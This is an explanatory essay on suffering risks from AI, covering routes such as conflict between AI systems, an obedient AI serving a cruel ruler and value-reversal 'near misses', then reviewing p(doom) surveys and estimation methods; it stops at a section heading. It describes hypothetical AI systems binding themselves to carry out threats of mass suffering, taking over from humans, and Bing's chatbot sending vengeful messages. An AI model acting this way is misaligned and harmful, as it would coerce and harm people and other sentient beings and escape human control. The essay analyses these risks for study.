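If settlers spread wildlife to other planets, Baumann classes the resulting suffering as an incidental s-risk because agents caused it. The same suffering would be a natural s-risk if it arose there without them. That would require planets with sentient animals to be common, and any civilisation able to help the animals to fail to do so. The Center notes that the Milky Way may have billions of planets capable of sustaining life. Future people might leave alien animals alone for the same reasons people leave wild animals alone now: they don't care, they have other priorities,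 or they fear making things worse, which is the only one of these reasons that better forecasting would weaken.

Baumann worries least about natural s-risks. Nobody has observed alien life, and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of astronomical suffering to appear. The lack of observations is better evidence against alien engineers than against alien animals, which would be very hard to detect. But animals that already exist elsewhere would suffer whatever happens on Earth unless someone eventually reached them, so the only thing left to forecast would be whether anyone helps them.

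### Conflict between powerful AI systems

Two AI systems could cause enormous suffering even if neither valued it. They would need to have comparable power and incompatible goals, and fail to reach a bargain. One would then have to threaten to create suffering that the other, or the people it serves, wants to prevent, and carry out that threat on a vast scale. Human wars are the precedent for such conflict. Baumann also expects a long conflict to worsen sadism, tribal hatred and the desire for revenge.

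The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that very intelligent AI systems could fight wars that leave both sides worse off, for the same reasons that rational states do. The Center cites 1995 work by the political scientist James Fearon, which explains how private information can prevent a settlement. Suppose two AI systems dispute resources worth 100, and each would lose 20 in a war, whoever wins. If both know that their chances are equal, each expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from war, so both prefer to split the resources evenly. But if each has private reasons to believe that it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60. No division of 100 gives both of them 60, so they fight.

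A threat can be carried out even when both sides would have preferred a deal. Threats won't work if everyone can see that the threatener will back down, so an AI may bind itself in advance to carry one out. Its opponent may have bound itself never to give in, to discourage blackmail. If neither learns of the other's commitment in time, the threat goes ahead.

AI systems might be much better than states at avoiding this. They could perhaps inspect each other's code, which would reduce bluffing, and make promises that they are technically unable to break. A single AI might also gain such a lead that it had no rivals worth threatening. Interest in the problem now extends beyond the small circle of s-risk researchers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats the dangers that arise among several AI systems as a subject in its own right, and its many co-authors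 include researchers at Meta and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Most failures between AI systems would be nothing like an s-risk, so this interest supports the first steps of the route more than the last.

### A cruel ruler with an obedient AI

An AI that does whatever its controller wants is dangerous if the controller wants to do harm. For this to lead to an s-risk, a person or regime must control an AI powerful enough to defeat all opposition, and must want other beings to suffer or believe that they deserve to. The regime must also last a very long time or have far more victims than there are people today. If it kept eight billion people, today's population, suffering without pause, it would need about 375 years to match the combined length of all human lives so far. A ruler who could create digital victims might need far less time.

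Baumann cites Hitler and Stalin as precedents, along with the cruel punishments that many states have used. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds psychological evidence that Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur in the same people, which suggests that those who enjoy harming others may also be unusually manipulative and eager for power. These correlations make a cruel ruler more likely than if rulers were chosen at random, but we can't infer from them how often such a person would win control of an AI.

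Earlier dictators were limited by soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and by their own deaths. Obedient AI could remove both limits by replacing the people who refuse and by enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler dies. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) lists human misuse, including surveillance, repression and punishment by governments, as one of three sources of AI-driven suffering. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* also warns that AI could concentrate political power and amplify harmful institutions.

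The desire to cause harm is the hardest condition to meet. Very few people want strangers to suffer for its own sake. Governments have mostly used cruelty for a purpose, such as frightening opponents, and a ruler whom machines had made invulnerable would need it less. Retribution is a partial exception, because people commonly feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. A ruler with fairly ordinary moral feelings could therefore still inflict terrible punishments. Most such punishments end, but Brian Tomasik points out on his website, Reducing Suffering, that many Christians and Muslims have for centuries regarded everlasting punishment as just.

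### An AI that is almost right

The last main route is what Tomasik and others call a "near miss", in which developers try to give an AI human values and get them almost right, but the small error does more harm than a large one would have. Tomasik illustrates this with two deliberately simple scenarios.

In the first, SignFlip, the AI contains a perfect description of human values, a function *V* that gives better futures higher scores. The developers tell the AI to bring about the future with the highest score. A bug or a cosmic ray then changes *V* to −*V*, so the AI aims for the future with the lowest score under *V*. The more accurately the developers described their values, the worse the result will be. If they had described only paperclips, the same error would have led to a future with very few paperclips, which would hardly matter.

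In the second scenario, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask the AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates astronomical numbers of minds with something like severe depression. Tomasik thinks this is perhaps slightly more realistic than SignFlip, but he expects it to contain far less suffering for a given amount of resources, because the AI would not be trying to produce suffering.

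Either scenario requires developers to try to give an AI human values and nearly succeed. The remaining error must concern welfare and go unnoticed until the AI is too powerful for anyone to correct. Small reversals do happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites an incident at OpenAI in which researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. In 2016 an employee of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to tell a colleague that a suspicious email was illegitimate, but typed "legitimate", and hackers gained access to the campaign chairman's account. A meaningless reply would have done less damage. Tomasik also describes how a Buddhist tradition of releasing captive animals has led hunters to trap birds and sell them to customers who want to free them.

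A complete reversal would probably be the easiest error to catch, because the AI would behave badly while it was still weak and independent teams could check the description of its values. A subtle misunderstanding of happiness might go undetected. The near-miss route also depends on developers giving an AI a description of human values to pursue on its own. If they build systems that follow instructions instead, near misses become less likely, but the character of the person giving the instructions matters more.

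More alignment research could raise or lower the chance of a near miss. The chance is close to zero with no alignment work, because an AI that aims to make paperclips isn't close to having human values, and it is zero with perfect alignment. Tomasik concludes that the chance peaks somewhere in between, but doesn't claim to know which side of the peak the world is on now.

Tomasik also calculates when it would be harmful to give an AI any concern about suffering. Suppose that a typical future contains one millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Concern about suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, while a sign flip would produce the whole amount, so the concern does more harm than good in expectation if the chance of a flip exceeds one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not commit to its conclusion. It assumes that the reversed AI would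 cause the maximum possible suffering. If the AI caused less, the break-even chance would be proportionally higher. He is also unsure whether near misses are worse than other failures overall, because an AI that had learned most human values might avoid the worst forms of suffering, whereas a paperclip maximiser running simulations would have no such inhibition.

### Why extinction used to look so much likelier

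Early discussions of AI risk often imagined one superintelligent system pursuing a single fixed goal as far as physics allowed. Nearly all the goals such a system might have are unrelated to sentient beings. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would kill people by using the matter and energy they need to live, but it would have no reason to keep anyone alive to suffer. Deliberate suffering seemed to require an AI whose goal centered on people's welfare but was reversed by mistake, so that it tried to harm them instead of helping them, and that looked like an unlikely accident.

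In a LessWrong discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2017 talk, one commenter pictured the possible designs for a superintelligence as a landscape. Most of it is a flat plain, where everyone dies. A tall, narrow peak represents success, and a far deeper pit of near misses surrounds it. The commenter had always assumed that s-risks could be ignored because they were much less likely than extinction, but now saw that this didn't follow. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, still calls human extinction the default outcome unless governments step in to halt development.

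The picture leaves out much of how companies now build AI. They train it on human writing, so its tendencies are not drawn at random from all possible goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites the vengeful messages that Bing's chatbot sent in 2023 as an example of what a system can pick up from this training. It also suggests that some training processes might favour a willingness to hurt others, for the same reasons that evolution produced it in humans. Companies also design AI to follow instructions, which makes it easier to imagine a cruel owner using it to cause suffering. Competition between several companies makes conflicts between their systems easier to imagine too.

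Suffering on that scale could also come about without malice or a technical failure. jonleighton and david-veldran emphasize uncontrolled AI that is aligned with flawed values. An AI that faithfully learned what most people now accept might treat animals and digital minds as badly as people treat farm animals, and then make that treatment permanent.

By late 2025, people outside the research organisations were also asking about these routes. One LessWrong user, CanYouFeelTheBenefits, asked how likely s-risks are compared with extinction from unaligned AI, and whether their likelihood depends on sociopathic or sadistic people controlling early AGIs. On the older view it would depend little on who controlled them, because nobody would stay in control for long.

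These changes make an s-risk depend less on a bizarre accident, but they don't establish that one is likely, because they also improve the prospects for a good future. Human writing contains much kindness as well as cruelty, and most people who give an AI instructions don't want to hurt anyone. The older picture also understated suffering, even on its own assumptions, because it left out the simulations that a paperclip maximiser might run.

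### Risk factors

Since the known routes may be only a few of those that exist, it helps to ask what would make many of them worse at once. Baumann (2019), in *Risk factors for s-risks*, an article that also appeared on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, borrows an idea from disaster planning. Weak government doesn't cause earthquakes, but it raises the number of deaths when one strikes. He names four factors that could do something similar for s-risks. Applied to the main routes, they work roughly as follows:

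| Risk factor | Digital minds and animals | Conflict between AI systems | Cruel ruler | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced technology | Allows vast populations | Makes vast threats possible | Extends a regime's reach and lifespan | Puts a flawed AI beyond correction |
| No effort at prevention | Nobody checks who can suffer | Nobody prepares for threats | Nobody limits the controller's power | Nobody tests for harmful errors |
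| Weak security and law | Owners can mistreat the minds they run | Nobody can enforce a settlement | Seizing control becomes easier | Nobody can stop a faulty system |
| Polarised values | Concern for the victims loses out | Compromise fails | Hatred creates targets | Little direct effect |

People may fail to prevent suffering on this scale because they don't know about a risk, don't care about its victims, or fear falling behind a competitor. Ignorance matters most when precautions have to be taken early. One such precaution is a "surrogate goal", which means making an AI also care about something trivial so that anyone making threats will target that instead of somebody's welfare. Developers would need to add this goal before the first threat.

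Greater concern for victims should reduce incidental and natural s-risks, but Baumann is unsure whether it would reduce agential ones. A threat to make others suffer works only against someone who cares about them, so a more compassionate world might give blackmailers more to threaten.

He suggests that strong defences may raise s-risks even more than strong offensive weapons, which are the usual military worry because they tempt states to strike first. If civilisation spreads between galaxies, the distances may make attack almost impossible. Nobody could then deter or stop a power that mistreated the minds in its own territory.

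Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Suppose advanced technology exists and few people care about suffering, but political institutions still take minority concerns seriously. Those few might still secure cheap protections for digital minds, much as people have introduced better methods of stunning animals before slaughter. If values were also polarised and the law too weak to enforce an agreement, they would probably achieve little.

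## What probabilities have been published, and does p(doom) already include s-risks?

Thousands of AI researchers have estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad, but no large survey appears to have asked them how likely an s-risk is. The questions they answered cover some s-risks, usually grouped with extinction, but not others. The few published estimates for s-risks come from a talk, two introductory guides and some forum posts, and none is a percentage.

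### The AI Impacts surveys

The most quoted figures for p(doom) come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). The third survey, the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, received answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Almost all its questions were the same as in earlier rounds.

For one question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among several kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median answer for "extremely bad" was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. The mean was 9%, down from 14% the year before.

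A separate question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts put it to different groups in three versions:

| Version in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
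| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian financial news site, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who published in six leading venues. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median doubled to 10% and the mean rose to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the six venues.

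An s-risk could count as "extremely bad" in the first question, since extinction is only an example, but the question is about the impact on humanity. The answers must add up to 100%, so respondents have to place every future they consider in some category. They would probably put a rich and happy human civilisation that depends on suffering digital minds under "extremely good". Most respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nobody knows how many of those good outcomes would involve large-scale suffering among other beings.

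The question about extinction or disempowerment covers an s-risk only if one of those outcomes also occurs. If an AI kills everyone and then runs simulations full of suffering minds, that counts as extinction, and if it takes over and keeps people alive in misery, that counts as disempowerment. Both scenarios would still count if nobody suffered afterwards, so the suffering doesn't change the probability. An s-risk in a world that humans still control doesn't count, unless the respondent considers most people to have been permanently disempowered by a few others.

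The 2023 answers can't be used to estimate s-risks by subtracting one question's figure from the other's. If "extremely bad" covers extinction and everything else that is equally terrible, subtracting extinction should leave the probability of the other terrible outcomes. But the mean was 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment, so the result is about −7%. Some respondents may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad, which would explain part of the difference. However, the "extremely bad" question also assumed that high-level machine intelligence gets built, which should have made its figure higher.

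The different versions of the second question show a similar problem. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the answers to the narrower version had a higher median and mean. Different people saw each version, so no individual was being inconsistent, but the wording evidently affected the answers. A probability for s-risks derived by comparing such answers would mostly reflect these effects.

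Some researchers object to the survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that they promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in free-text answers. That is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. Dietterich's objection would apply even more strongly to a question about s-risks, because many respondents would never have considered the idea.

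### The same question, other respondents

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University that used the AI Impacts wording with small changes. Before the event, the mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are unlikely to be typical, and they had to pick from ranges such as 40–60% instead of writing a number. The survey also added a phrase about AI development continuing "unimpeded", and it took place more than two years after the researchers were surveyed, when AI had advanced considerably.

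*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers to the AI Impacts question from 241 models from 33 developers, averaging five answers per model. The overall figure of 10% is the same as the median among human researchers in the fourth round. This is weak confirmation at best, because the models learned from human writing, which includes much discussion of AI risk and of earlier surveys.

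People who work on existential risk full time give higher figures than most AI researchers. In February 2026, before that year's Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave at least 70%. The respondents were leading figures in AI safety and related fields, and most had presumably chosen their work because they thought the danger was serious. Critics also complained that the organisers had mainly invited people who shared a particular set of views.

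The attendees' comments show that the word "disempowerment" can cover very different futures. One person put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's existed. A third thought the term was hard to define because most people already have little control over how they spend their time. The same survey answer could therefore refer to a pleasant life under the care of machines or to endless captivity.

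In the discussion below the results, one participant put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at 35%, and mostly agreed with another researcher's guess that a takeover would lead to literal extinction in about a quarter of cases. Together, these figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction (0.35 × 0.25) and about a 26% chance of a takeover that some people survive. Nobody in that exchange estimated how well the survivors would live, which would determine whether the 26% included any s-risks that affect humans.

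### Counting deaths and damage

Some surveys avoid the vagueness of "disempowerment" by asking about events that are easier to observe. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth wave, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe under two scenarios for progress by 2030: a slow one, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans in both mental and physical tasks.

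| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures include an s-risk only through the deaths that come with it. They would count a pandemic that killed a billion people, even if everyone else recovered and lived well, but not a regime that kept eight billion people alive in agony or one that tormented trillions of digital minds. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about democracy. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Such a shift would make it easier for a cruel ruler to cause an s-risk, but nearly all past authoritarian governments have been far too limited to cause one.

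A second approach covers many more kinds of harm over a much shorter period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts can revise their answers over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They thought 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments added no special precautions. With pragmatic precautions, they still put five above 10%, including the centralisation of power and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks.

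The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses "catastrophe" for much smaller harms than those meant in discussions of p(doom). Its examples include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, and the collapse of democratic norms. The experts considered ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, civil rights and privacy, and a terrible dictatorship could score highly in several of them. But the study covers only the period to 2030, and almost every route to an s-risk would take longer. Its high percentages therefore provide very little evidence about the likelihood of s-risks, even though some of the risks it covers might eventually lead to them.

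The next table shows whether the main questions would count several possible s-risks. It applies equally to the survey before the Summit on Existential Security and the AI Impacts question about extinction, except that the Summit question covers only the period up to 2100.

| Future with astronomical suffering | Extinction or disempowerment | "Extremely bad" for humanity | More than 10% of people die within five years |
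|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone and runs suffering simulations | Counts as extinction | Counts | Counts |
| An AI keeps people alive in misery | Counts as disempowerment | Counts | Left out, if most people survive |
| A cruel ruler uses obedient AI to torment people for ages | Unclear, because a human is in charge | Counts | Left out, unless the regime kills enough people |
| Humanity prospers from the labour of suffering digital minds | Left out | Probably left out | Left out |
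| Human settlers spread wild animals across many planets | Left out | Probably left out | Left out |

No single question covers every row, and where a future does count, its probability is combined with those of other futures. A p(doom) of 10% is compatible with an s-risk probability close to zero, if doom would be quick and painless, or well above 10%, if most of the suffering happens in futures where humans do well. The second possibility depends heavily on the definition of an s-risk. If an outcome has to be worse than extinction to qualify, a respondent who would rather have the prosperous human future than no future at all would not count the last two rows.

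### Surveys about existential catastrophe

Questions about existential catastrophe in general, or about the value of the whole future, should cover more s-risks than questions about deaths. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports on a survey sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. Its definition of existential catastrophe included outcomes in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. The median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%.

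The survey was mainly meant to find out what form researchers expected the catastrophe to take. Respondents assumed that one had occurred and divided the probability among five scenarios and a category for everything else. In the first scenario, a single hostile superintelligence takes over the world. In the second, many AI systems learn to seek influence and eventually push humans aside. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. The fourth was a war that AI makes worse, and the fifth was deliberate misuse of AI. Clarke and colleagues chose these five because they had received the most attention in earlier discussions of AI risk.

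None of the five scenarios is defined by suffering. In the first, the future would contain "very little of what we value", which fits an empty universe better than one full of misery. An s-risk could still arise within several of them, especially misuse. Otherwise it would belong under "other scenarios", which received the highest median, 20%, against 10% to 12.5% for each of the five. Someone who gave the median answer to both questions would put the chance of an AI catastrophe of some other kind at 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. Suffering might account for anywhere from none to all of that 2%. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, but Clarke and colleagues published only a short version of the results, without these descriptions.

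Respondents also rated their confidence in their answers from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as sure as they would be about the odds of a fair die roll). The median was 2. If specialists were that unsure about the scenarios they had discussed most, there is little reason to expect more confident answers about s-risks.

In May 2021 an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent a still broader question to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". Forty-four replied. Their median estimate was 20% for a loss caused by too little technical research on AI safety, and 30% for a loss caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted.

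This wording includes any s-risk that ruins the future, but it also includes much milder disappointments. One respondent complained that it could describe either a great future that might have been drastically better or a future with very negative value. That person tried to give a number between the two readings, and would have given a lower one for the second alone. Because the survey combined the two, nobody can tell how much of the 20% or 30% concerned futures that are worse than nothing. The survey also left out s-risks from AI systems that do exactly what a cruel owner wants.

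Individuals have sometimes been clearer about which disaster they mean. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave several probabilities instead of one. He gave a 22% chance to an AI takeover. For the ten years after the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, he gave a 20% chance that most humans would die and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future. These events overlap, so their probabilities should not be added together. The 46% is more than twice the 20% because a future can go permanently wrong while most people stay alive. A permanent s-risk could come under the 46%, but Christiano did not give suffering a separate probability.

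### The estimates for s-risks

Of the few published comparisons with extinction, Max Daniel's 2017 talk gives s-risks the highest relative likelihood. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's text of the talk, he argued that they were "not much more unlikely" than extinction from AI. People usually react at first by thinking that suffering on a cosmic scale is absurd when humans have not even reached Mars. Daniel attributed this partly to the well-known bias of judging how likely an event is by how easily one can recall an example, which leads people to underestimate the chance of events that have never happened.

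Daniel argued that s-risks need no technology that people worried about AI don't already expect. They depend mainly on superintelligent AI and digital minds, and could come about by accident or through conflict, without evil intent. He concluded that anyone who worries about existential risk from AI but not about s-risks has the burden of proof.

This argument makes it harder to dismiss s-risks, but it doesn't show that they are nearly as likely as extinction, because two outcomes can depend on the same technology and have very different probabilities. A misaligned AI can cause extinction whether or not machines can have experiences. It can cause an s-risk through digital minds only if it also creates such minds, does so in vast numbers, and makes them suffer. If each of these three conditions has an even chance given the ones before it, together they reduce the probability by a factor of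 eight. S-risks can also arise without a misaligned AI, which raises their total probability. Daniel did not estimate the net effect.

In a LessWrong discussion of the talk, one user was struck that an s-risk might be over a million times worse than an existential catastrophe without being a million times less likely. This sets only a lower bound on the probability, and almost any figure that people argue about would satisfy it. Another user guessed in reply that s-risks were about 100 times less likely. Of the causes Daniel described, only conflict and a category labelled with question marks made much sense to this user as routes to what they called "optimized suffering".

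Optimised suffering is suffering that an agent produces as efficiently as it can, as SignFlip, an AI with reversed values, would in Tomasik's example. According to the same reply, even a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, should care only about this kind, because it would be so much worse than any accidental kind. Daniel's definition includes accidents, and he considered evil intent a tiny part of the problem. The two estimates therefore differ much less than they seem to, since an s-risk of any kind could be nearly as likely as extinction even if the optimised kind were 100 times less likely.

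A later forum post starts from the chance of a "multipolar takeoff", in which several AI systems become extremely powerful at about the same time. Its author argued that this is more likely if AI improves gradually and competitors stay close together, and put the chance of an s-risk at "probably just 1/10th of that", calling the figure a wild guess. A 50% chance of a multipolar takeoff would then mean a 5% chance of an s-risk, while someone who expects a single AI to pull far ahead might get well below 1%. The post treats conflict as the main route to an s-risk because a conflict needs at least two sides and humans would be too weak to be one of them. It gives no separate estimate for a cruel ruler or a near miss, either of which could cause an s-risk with only one powerful AI.

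The same post mentions an objection the author had heard, that s-risks are a tenth as likely as extinction and therefore not a priority. The author disputed the conclusion but not the figure. The figure is easy to confuse with the author's own guess, which also involves one tenth, but the two estimates match only if extinction and a multipolar takeoff are considered equally likely.

80,000 Hours says it doesn't know how likely s-risks are, and that much depends on the definition. It thinks the future will very likely contain at least some suffering, and potentially far more than Earth has seen so far, because there may be many more individuals. But it guesses that the chance of an outcome worse than extinction is "very low", and much lower than the chance of extinction itself, because agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering, and there may be strong incentives to prevent the worst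 outcomes. As reasons for concern, it cites the precedents of factory farming and slavery, and the power advanced technology gives people to carry out cruel aims.

The table brings these estimates together, along with the one from the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide.

| Source | Event | Estimate | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel, 2017 | Severe suffering far beyond all past suffering on Earth | "Not much more unlikely" than extinction from AI | Same technologies, and no need for evil intent |
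| One LessWrong user, 2017 | S-risks, including some that leave a few people happy | Less than a million times less likely than an existential catastrophe | First impression of Daniel's argument |
| Another LessWrong user, 2017 | Apparently optimised suffering | About 100 times less likely than an existential catastrophe | Only conflict and unknown causes seem plausible |
| Author of a forum post | S-risk, mainly through conflict between AI systems | A tenth of the chance of a multipolar takeoff | "Wild guess" |
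| People the post's author had talked to or read | S-risk | A tenth of the chance of extinction | None given |
| 80,000 Hours | Vastly more suffering than Earth has seen | Possible, with no figure | The future may contain far more individuals |
| 80,000 Hours | An outcome worse than extinction | "Very low", much lower than extinction | Most agents avoid suffering, but there are bad precedents |
| Center on Long-Term Risk's guide | The worst s-risks | Much less likely than extinction | No calculation |

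### Why the estimates cannot be averaged

Only four of the eight rows contain a number, and all four numbers are ratios, so a reader needs a probability of extinction to convert them into s-risk probabilities. A 10% probability of extinction from AI gives an s-risk probability of 1% under the "one tenth" view and 0.1% under the "100 times less likely" view. A 1% probability of extinction gives 0.1% and 0.01%. Someone who changed their extinction estimate would therefore change their s-risk estimate too, even if they had learned nothing about suffering.

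The outcome that s-risks are compared with also varies. One row uses a multipolar takeoff, others use extinction, and others use existential catastrophe, which is more likely than extinction because it includes more. In his talk, Daniel first compares s-risks with "AI-related extinction risk" and later with "AI-related x-risks", as if they were the same. If extinction has a 5% chance and an existential catastrophe of any kind 20%, his claim could mean that the chance of s-risks is slightly below 5% or slightly below 20%.

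The events in the table range from any suffering that exceeds Earth's past total to suffering that an agent maximises on purpose. The sources don't give a deadline for the event. AI could cause extinction within decades, but some s-risks would require interstellar settlement and might be thousands of years away. A forecast that stopped in 2100, as many estimates of p(doom) do, would miss most of them. None of the sources gives a range of uncertainty, though some admit that their figure is a guess.

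These estimates come from very few people, who are closely connected. Two organisations and one of their former staff account for half the rows, and the numerical ratios come from three forum users. The LessWrong users were replying to Daniel, the organisation he worked for became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and 80,000 Hours recommends his talk and points readers to the Center. Their agreement that s-risks are probably less likely than extinction is therefore not several independent pieces of evidence. Nobody seems to have published estimates from a panel of experts or practised forecasters using a common definition.

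In 2025, the LessWrong user CanYouFeelTheBenefits asked how s-risks compare with extinction and whether anyone had published rough probabilities. Someone replied that there was no consensus and that many people thought s-risks very unlikely compared with either extinction or success, but gave no figure. The user then asked for just an order of magnitude, such as one in a thousand or one in a million.

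## How could the probability be estimated, and how far could it be trusted?

There are no past s-risks to count, so even an order-of-magnitude estimate has to rest on indirect evidence. Researchers face the same problem with human extinction. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They rated the methods behind these claims on rigour (how well a method uses scarce evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles doubt), accessibility (how easily a small research group can apply it) and utility (how much it helps with decisions).

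| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical data and simple chains of events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured expert discussion | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
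| Forecasts weighted by track record | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The more rigorous methods tend to be harder to use, and Beard and colleagues found that no single method was best overall. About 45% of the sources they reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. The published estimates for s-risks are also individual judgements.

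### Breaking a route into steps

One way to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event is to break the path to it into steps that people understand better, then multiply the probabilities of each step given the earlier ones. To use invented numbers for the digital-minds route, suppose there is a 10% chance that an economy running on vast numbers of digital minds will ever exist. If it does, there is a 20% chance that the minds can suffer, and if they can, a 50% chance that their work makes huge numbers of them suffer. The probability of an s-risk by this route is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1%.

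The 20% and the 50% are conditional probabilities, which apply only if the earlier steps have happened. For example, someone might think there is a 40% chance that digital minds in general can suffer, but expect people to build them in vast numbers mainly after concluding that they feel nothing. If that conclusion is at all reliable, the right figure for the second step is below 40%.

Small errors in the steps can produce a large error in the answer. If every estimate is twice what it should be, the correct answer is 5% × 10% × 25%, or 0.125%. If every estimate is half what it should be, the correct answer is 20% × 40% × 100%, or 8%, which is 64 times as high.

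If the errors are independent, the ends of that range are less likely than the middle. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of two. The corrected probability is then 8% one time in eight, 2% three times in eight, 0.5% three times in eight and 0.125% one time in eight. The average is about 1.95%, nearly double the original estimate, because errors that raise the probability move it much further than errors that lower it. A person who accepts these error margins should therefore state a probability of about 2%, even though there is a 50% chance that the corrected probability is 0.5% or less.

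But the errors might not be independent. A person who is gloomy about one step may be gloomy about all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons. If a general outlook affects estimates for such different dangers, it probably also affects estimates for successive steps of one danger, which would make the extreme answers of 0.125% and 8% more likely.

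The method has produced large disagreements even where better evidence exists. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses will start a pandemic. Both used the same simple chain, in which somebody catches the virus in a laboratory and the safety measures then fail to contain it, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Laboratories keep records of accidents that can inform such estimates, but no records exist for economies that run on digital minds.

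*Quantitative AI risk assessment* recently applied a more elaborate version of this method to AI, with nine models of cyberattacks in which criminals use AI. Each model starts with the risk without AI and divides the attack into measurable factors. Experts then judge how much an AI's score on a relevant test should change each factor. Most of this can't be transferred to s-risks because s-risks have no existing rate for AI to raise or lower, so only the expert judgement would remain.

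### Does having many routes make an s-risk likely?

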